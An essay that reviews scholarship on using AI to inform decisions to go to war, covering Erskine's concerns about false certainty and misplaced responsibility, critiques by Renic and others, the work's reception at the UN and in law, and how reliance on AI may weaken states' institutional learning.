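Vold is particularly interested in intuition. A researcher who interviewed thirty current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers concluded that they make key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. But good intuition develops through repeated practice where it is safe to fail, and hardly any leader gets that kind of practice at starting wars. The shortage of past cases that limits a model's forecasts is therefore also a problem for human experts, and a critic who cites it against AI should be equally wary of a general's instinct.

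The international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes propose the most promising use of AI for restraint. Their brief in the same report concerns nuclear crises, in which each side may mistake the other's fear for aggression. Leaders need what Wheeler and Holmes call security dilemma sensibility, the ability to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have caused that fear. Wheeler and Holmes think AI could encourage this by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts miss. They explore this idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders.

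Used this way, a system would give leaders an additional explanation of an adversary's behaviour, which is the opposite of singularity. This use has only theoretical support so far, since a thought experiment can't show that a frightened president would listen. Wheeler and Holmes want AI to complement direct contact between leaders, because they doubt that data can replace the trust people build face to face.

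### Renic's case against optimising the decision

The military ethicist Neil Renic accepts that the human record is dismal but doubts that AI will improve it. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) looks at two principles that seem well suited to calculation. One is the chance of success. The other tells states to avoid limited uses of force, such as a single missile strike, when these are likely to grow into a war.

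Some of Renic's objections are technical. Training data may be biased, and it may be hard to find out why an opaque system went wrong. Data on 145 countries' armed forces can cover equipment, money and geography, but not morale, will or luck. Better systems could reduce some of these problems, and a forecaster can allow for morale without measuring it exactly.

Renic's deeper objection is that success has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean taking back Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. A model can estimate the chance of each, but people have to decide which is worth fighting for. Renic thinks relying on AI will make leaders forget this and treat war as an engineering problem. American officials did something similar in Vietnam, where they measured progress by the number of enemy dead and underestimated North Vietnam's will to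 continue.

NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011 is the more telling example. Renic argues that an AI system would surely have predicted a quick military victory, and that it would have been right. But the forecast would have been too narrow, because the country fell apart politically after the victory and slave markets later appeared there.

Renic goes further than Erskine here. Erskine objects to certainty that the evidence doesn't support, so a well-calibrated system that offered several answers would meet much of her objection. Renic's objection would apply even to a perfect forecast, because leaders also need what Renic calls a tragic sensibility, an awareness that foresight has limits and that some injustices have no military remedy. Renic would keep some deliberate inefficiency in the process so that people have time to argue about aims.

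Renic also expects AI to encourage action for its own sake. People tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing, as goalkeepers do when they dive for a penalty they might have saved by standing still. As a warning, Renic cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Those personnel were already at war, and the reports don't show that a cabinet would approve a new war as quickly.

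The historical cases support Renic's point about aims better than they support the prediction about AI. American officials focused on body counts without any machine learning, and a government considering intervention in Libya today could ask an AI system what the country would look like five years after a victory. The answer would be a conditional forecast and might be unreliable, but asking would at least raise the question in cabinet. Whether AI narrows or widens the debate probably depends a good deal on what leaders ask, and a leader who already wants a war has little reason to ask about the aftermath.

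## Erskine's remedies, the article's reception and the later argument about how states learn

Erskine's remedies are mostly for leaders who would hold back from an unjustified war if they understood their tools better. Her brief in the Australian National University report makes four recommendations:

1. Teach political and military leaders how these systems work, what they can't do and how tentative their outputs are. Erskine hopes this will discourage leaders from deferring to a forecast and forgetting the alternatives, so it mainly addresses predicted permissibility.
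2. State explicitly that responsibility for going to war stays with leaders, the executive and the legislature, whatever the software advised. This addresses misplaced responsibility.
3. Design the systems so that nobody can easily mistake them for responsible agents. Developers would avoid making them seem human, build in warnings about their limits and add cues that remind users whose decision it is. This also addresses misplaced responsibility, though a warning about limits might temper false certainty too.
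4. Adopt "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", meaning new norms on whether, when and how states may use such systems in judging whether to go to war. These could address either risk, depending on what they require.

### Could the remedies work?

The evidence on education is limited. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets accepted wrong AI advice less often than the public did, but they did not compare cadets before and after a course on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most often. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a one-hour briefing could make a wary minister trust AI more.

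What leaders learn probably matters as much as how long they spend on it. A cabinet would gain less from a general lesson that the software relies on statistics than from knowing how often its particular system raises false alarms. The sociologist Jenny Davis, who wrote another brief in the same report, would focus instead on senior officers and intelligence specialists. She wants them at the centre of the decision, with enough technical training to question a system's output. This seems more realistic than relying on a prime minister's training, since specialists usually have more time to learn and may stay through several changes of government.

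Warnings on a screen are easy to add, but officials would have to keep them in the short summary that a minister reads. Users also resist complications. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) describe an American military planning tool from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method it offered. They add that a powerful user who dislikes a restricted system may turn to the public version of a chatbot instead.

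Most leaders already accept in principle that they remain responsible. Erskine worries about what they feel and do in a crisis, which a specific duty is more likely to change than a declaration of responsibility. A government could require the attorney general to sign a statement that the threat is imminent, giving grounds other than the software's forecast. It could also require the foreign minister to list the peaceful options that officials have tried. In the imagined case of the cabinet that approved an air strike, this second rule would have made someone telephone the neighbouring government.

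Erskine and Miller report that Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist in Erskine's project, proposes going further. To close responsibility gaps, Sienknecht would set up an advisory oversight body that helps designated people take on responsibility for decisions involving AI. This might work where the gaps are real, but it could make Erskine's problem worse by giving ministers another way to avoid responsibility that was always theirs.

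Erskine does not specify what the supplementary responsibilities would be, but other briefs in the report contain possibilities. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear weapons, would limit what states use AI-assisted warnings for. Deeks would let machines replace people only if the machines were more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's.

Getting states to agree on such rules would be hard. Erskine and Miller expect governments to resist limits on their internal decisions, and secrecy would stop outsiders from checking compliance. Leaders might also sincerely profess the new norms while complying with them less, as Erskine thinks could happen with the old ones. But a state can check its own forecasts more carefully without its rivals' agreement, and it has a selfish reason to do so, since a mistaken war would harm it.

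### Reception within the project

Most of the article's visible influence has come through the project that produced it. In July 2024 the researchers discussed their draft recommendations at a one-day roundtable with nine Australian officials, five from the Department of Defence, two from foreign affairs, and one each from industry and home affairs. They included the Navy's director of warfare innovation and the foreign ministry's chief counsel, whose jobs could plausibly involve adopting such software or advising on the legality of a war. The officials commented on the briefs, but the researchers took sole responsibility for the content, so the meeting shows that the project had access to officials but not that they agreed with its recommendations.

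The researchers sent an abridged version of their report to the United Nations before the Department of Defence received the final version in August 2025. The abridged version, an Australian National University document, is now in the UN's disarmament library. It was a response to the General Assembly's December 2024 request that the Secretary-General collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. In it, the researchers described AI as likely to worsen organisations' existing faults. They softened this point in the final report, writing that AI may either degrade or enhance organisations' decisions.

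The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 includes a seven-page summary of the recommendations. Erskine and Miller write that the articles in their 2026 collection "both prompted and foreshadowed" the UN's wider interest. The project had been working on the subject since 2022, so "foreshadowed" is fair. Their evidence for "prompted" is the summary, which is weaker support because the General Assembly had already asked for the views the Secretary-General was summarising.

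That collection, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, appeared in January 2026 in the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, with an introduction and thirteen research articles. In it, Erskine and Miller use the 2024 article to support their claim that leaders who see AI as human may feel "off the moral hook". The discussion continued at a roundtable in Brighton in June 2026. The British International Studies Association's programme entry, *AI and Resort-to-Force Decision Making (Prospects, Peril, and Proposed Policies)* (2026), repeats the opening of the collection's introduction almost word for word.

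### Use by outsiders

The clearest independent use of the article is in international law. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, published in *International Law Studies*, examines whether AI could help a state judge if armed self-defence is necessary and proportionate. Roscini, a law professor at the University of Westminster, was not one of the project's researchers. The paper takes a definition of AI from page 176 of Erskine's article and a description of decision-support systems from page 177, and cites page 184 on the difficulty of reviewing decisions based on opaque systems.

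Roscini makes more important use of page 183, to answer some commentators who have suggested that if AI predicts attacks better than people do, the law should let states defend themselves earlier. On this view, if a model estimated that an erratic head of state would sooner or later attack a neighbour, the neighbour might be entitled to remove that leader long before an attack was imminent. Roscini cites Erskine's warning that states may treat as given "no more than forecasts of possible future scenarios". Roscini adds that even certainty about a distant attack would not make force necessary, because a long wait leaves more time to prevent the attack peacefully.

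This exchange gives predicted permissibility some support, although Erskine expects leaders to lower the standard for war without quite noticing, while the commentators would lower it openly because predictions are better. Roscini also suggests that a system reporting a 90 per cent chance of attack should at least have to provide the grounds for that figure, a rule that could serve as one of Erskine's supplementary responsibilities.

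Other signs of influence are weaker. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites Erskine and Miller's introduction to the 2024 special issue, but not "Before Algorithmic Armageddon" itself. In *Promise or peril?*, written for the British Academy, McCauley (2026) argues that decision-support systems could change the norms and thresholds of warfare. That is close to Erskine's conclusion, but McCauley may have reached it independently.

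Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the article. This is weak evidence that the argument is right, because few outside readers have engaged with it in print.

### How a state could lose the ability to learn

In the 2026 collection, Erskine and Davis added a third risk to the two in the 2024 article, concerning what they call institutional learning. They had presented the argument in June 2025 as *‘Borgs in the Org’ and the Decision to Wage War*. They say a state learns when it reflects on what it did and then changes its rules, procedures or culture in a way that outlasts the officials involved. An official who comes to regret a war has learned something, but the state hasn't learned if that official retires and its procedures stay the same.

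A state's ability to learn gives outsiders one way to influence it. When other governments condemn its war, the state may examine its conduct and reform. Erskine and Davis fear that heavy use of AI will weaken this ability through disuse, a process they call institutional atrophy, until criticism has little effect.

Erskine and Davis use the phrase "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine species in *Star Trek*, to describe AI spread throughout a state's procedures. They have in mind many systems, rather than a single AI adviser that a cabinet could exclude from a meeting. These systems would assess threats, compare options and predict consequences, and officials would feed the results of one analysis into the next. Erskine and Davis think this use of AI would hinder learning in four ways.

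It would disrupt deliberation by sending information along new routes that cut across old chains of command and their routines for reviewing decisions. Representatives of Rhombus Power, the consultancy that says it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, have urged the American government to reorganise processes "designed around the inputs of human beings". Erskine and Davis accept that a state may repair this kind of damage in time.

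It would also obscure decisions, because even a model's developers often can't explain a particular output.

A whole institution could come to defer to automated forecasts. In the weaker form of this "institutional automation bias", individual deference accumulates. An analyst accepts a model's forecast, a superior accepts the analyst's report, and the cabinet thinks two people have checked the forecast. In the stronger form, the rules change. The state cuts the time it allows for checking automated forecasts, officials begin to see the checks as redundant, and eventually the state abolishes them. A sceptical official would then have no procedure for checking a forecast. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of hurried reviews for Israel's Lavender system, which looked like a wartime example, were probably incorrect.

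Finally, models trained on the past could tie policy to what states have done before. Erskine and Davis overstate this when they suggest that options without a precedent become inconceivable. An official can ask a current language model for proposals that no state has tried, although the model would have little evidence for forecasting how they would turn out. Relying on precedent also doesn't always favour war, since it might strengthen the habit of negotiation in a state that has long settled its disputes that way.

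### Britain's Iraq Inquiry as a test

Erskine and Davis's main example of institutional learning is Britain's response to the Iraq War. Britain joined the American-led invasion in March 2003, and in 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced a public inquiry. Its chairman, John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that military action had not been a last resort and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Chilcot also found that the government had presented the danger from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty, so the problem Erskine fears from AI can arise without it. Officials then reviewed how advice and information move through the national security staff and how the government corrects a failing strategy. Erskine and Davis don't claim that the reforms were perfect or will prevent another unjust war.

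If AI had supplied much of the advice, a similar inquiry would face different obstacles at each step:

1. Establish what ministers knew. Saved outputs would help with this.
2. Establish why their advisers believed it. An inquiry can question an analyst about a source, but an opaque model may give no reliable account of why it rated a threat as high.
3. Judge whether the war was justified on the information available. AI would obstruct this less, because the inquiry's members can examine the diplomatic record for themselves.
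4. Work out what to change. If nobody can tell whether bad data, a faulty model or careless reading caused the error, nobody knows which of them to fix.
5. Carry out the reform. Built-in deference could prevent this even after a good diagnosis, especially if officials can no longer do the work without the system.

Opaque AI advice would therefore have done little to protect Tony Blair's government from the verdict that war was not a last resort. It would have done more to hinder later governments from learning lessons.

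Software could also leave a better record than people do. A government can save the data it gave a model, the exact version it used and every output, while ministers forget conversations or remember them in flattering ways. Erskine and Davis anticipate this objection and reply that a saved output records what the system produced but not why, which leaves reviewers with an influential document they can't interpret. They concede that human deliberation about war was never transparent either, but Britain still managed to review it.

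Their reply overlooks that reviewers could rerun the saved model without a doubtful source and see whether the forecast changed, which no inquiry can do with an analyst. This would show which inputs mattered even if nobody understood how the model worked. But many models give different answers to the same question, so reviewers would need to repeat the test, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the government used. Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable because, as Müller and colleagues point out, its explanation may differ from the reasoning it used.

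Sarah Logan, another contributor to the collection, proposes a fallback for cases without good records. According to Erskine and Miller's summary, she would borrow from the rules of evidence in international criminal law so that reviewers could assign shares of accountability without complete documents or certainty.

### Is institutional learning necessary for restraint?

Erskine and Davis claim that the ability to learn is necessary for a state to internalize a norm. They don't claim that it is sufficient, because a state can review a war, decide that it was right and carry on as before.

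Whether they are right depends on what it means to take a norm to heart. If it means adopting the norm after reflection, the claim is true almost by definition. If it means reliably holding back from war, a state can come to do that in other ways. Japan renounced war in its 1947 constitution under American occupation, without first holding an inquiry like Chilcot's. Voters can replace a warlike government with a cautious one, and a state may hold back only because it fears sanctions.

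Erskine and Davis could answer that restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the voters' mood or the threat of sanctions, and that Japan has kept its commitment through decades of argument at home. That seems reasonable, but it narrows the claim to how long restraint lasts. AI could also weaken a necessary ability without destroying it. A state that reviewed its wars less well than Britain did might still review them well enough, and Erskine and Davis offer no measure of how much of this ability AI would take away. They present the argument as a first outline for later research to test.

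### The people who put the systems into use

Records that could help an inquiry will exist only if someone arranged to keep them before the war. Müller and colleagues think researchers have neglected the people who would do this, whom they call integrators. These are the project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface specialists who fit a developer's system into a government's routines. Erskine's 2024 argument concerns what leaders believe about a machine. Müller and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, because developers seldom understand war and politics, leaders seldom understand the technology, and integrators have to understand both.

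Two of their historical examples show people misusing technology that worked. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. In 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen on the encrypted messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one of them had saved the wrong number in a phone.

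Failures of this kind at least come to light. A needless first strike may not, so integrators can't rely on learning from mistakes.

Müller and colleagues therefore propose ten "pillars" to guide the work, from asking whether the state should use the system at all to planning for emergencies. They apply these to an imagined government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model to advise on war. Its integrators would log the model's inputs and outputs, and build a separate system to check its advice against legal and military doctrine. They would also require several people to verify that advice independently before an attack, and keep a way to shut the model down. These measures would do more than an on-screen warning to make officials reconsider a forecast. Müller and colleagues report that the pillars have worked in industry, research and teaching, but the application to war is hypothetical.

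Müller and colleagues worry that integrators' low rank will lead them to keep quiet about problems, or let a politician overrule or dismiss them. Testing is also difficult, because very few people ever make these decisions and elections keep replacing them. Müller and colleagues want governments to treat integration as complex, safety-critical work and give integrators the standing that such work requires. A prime minister could still overrule a senior integrator, and on Erskine's account probably should be able to, since the prime minister has to answer for the war.
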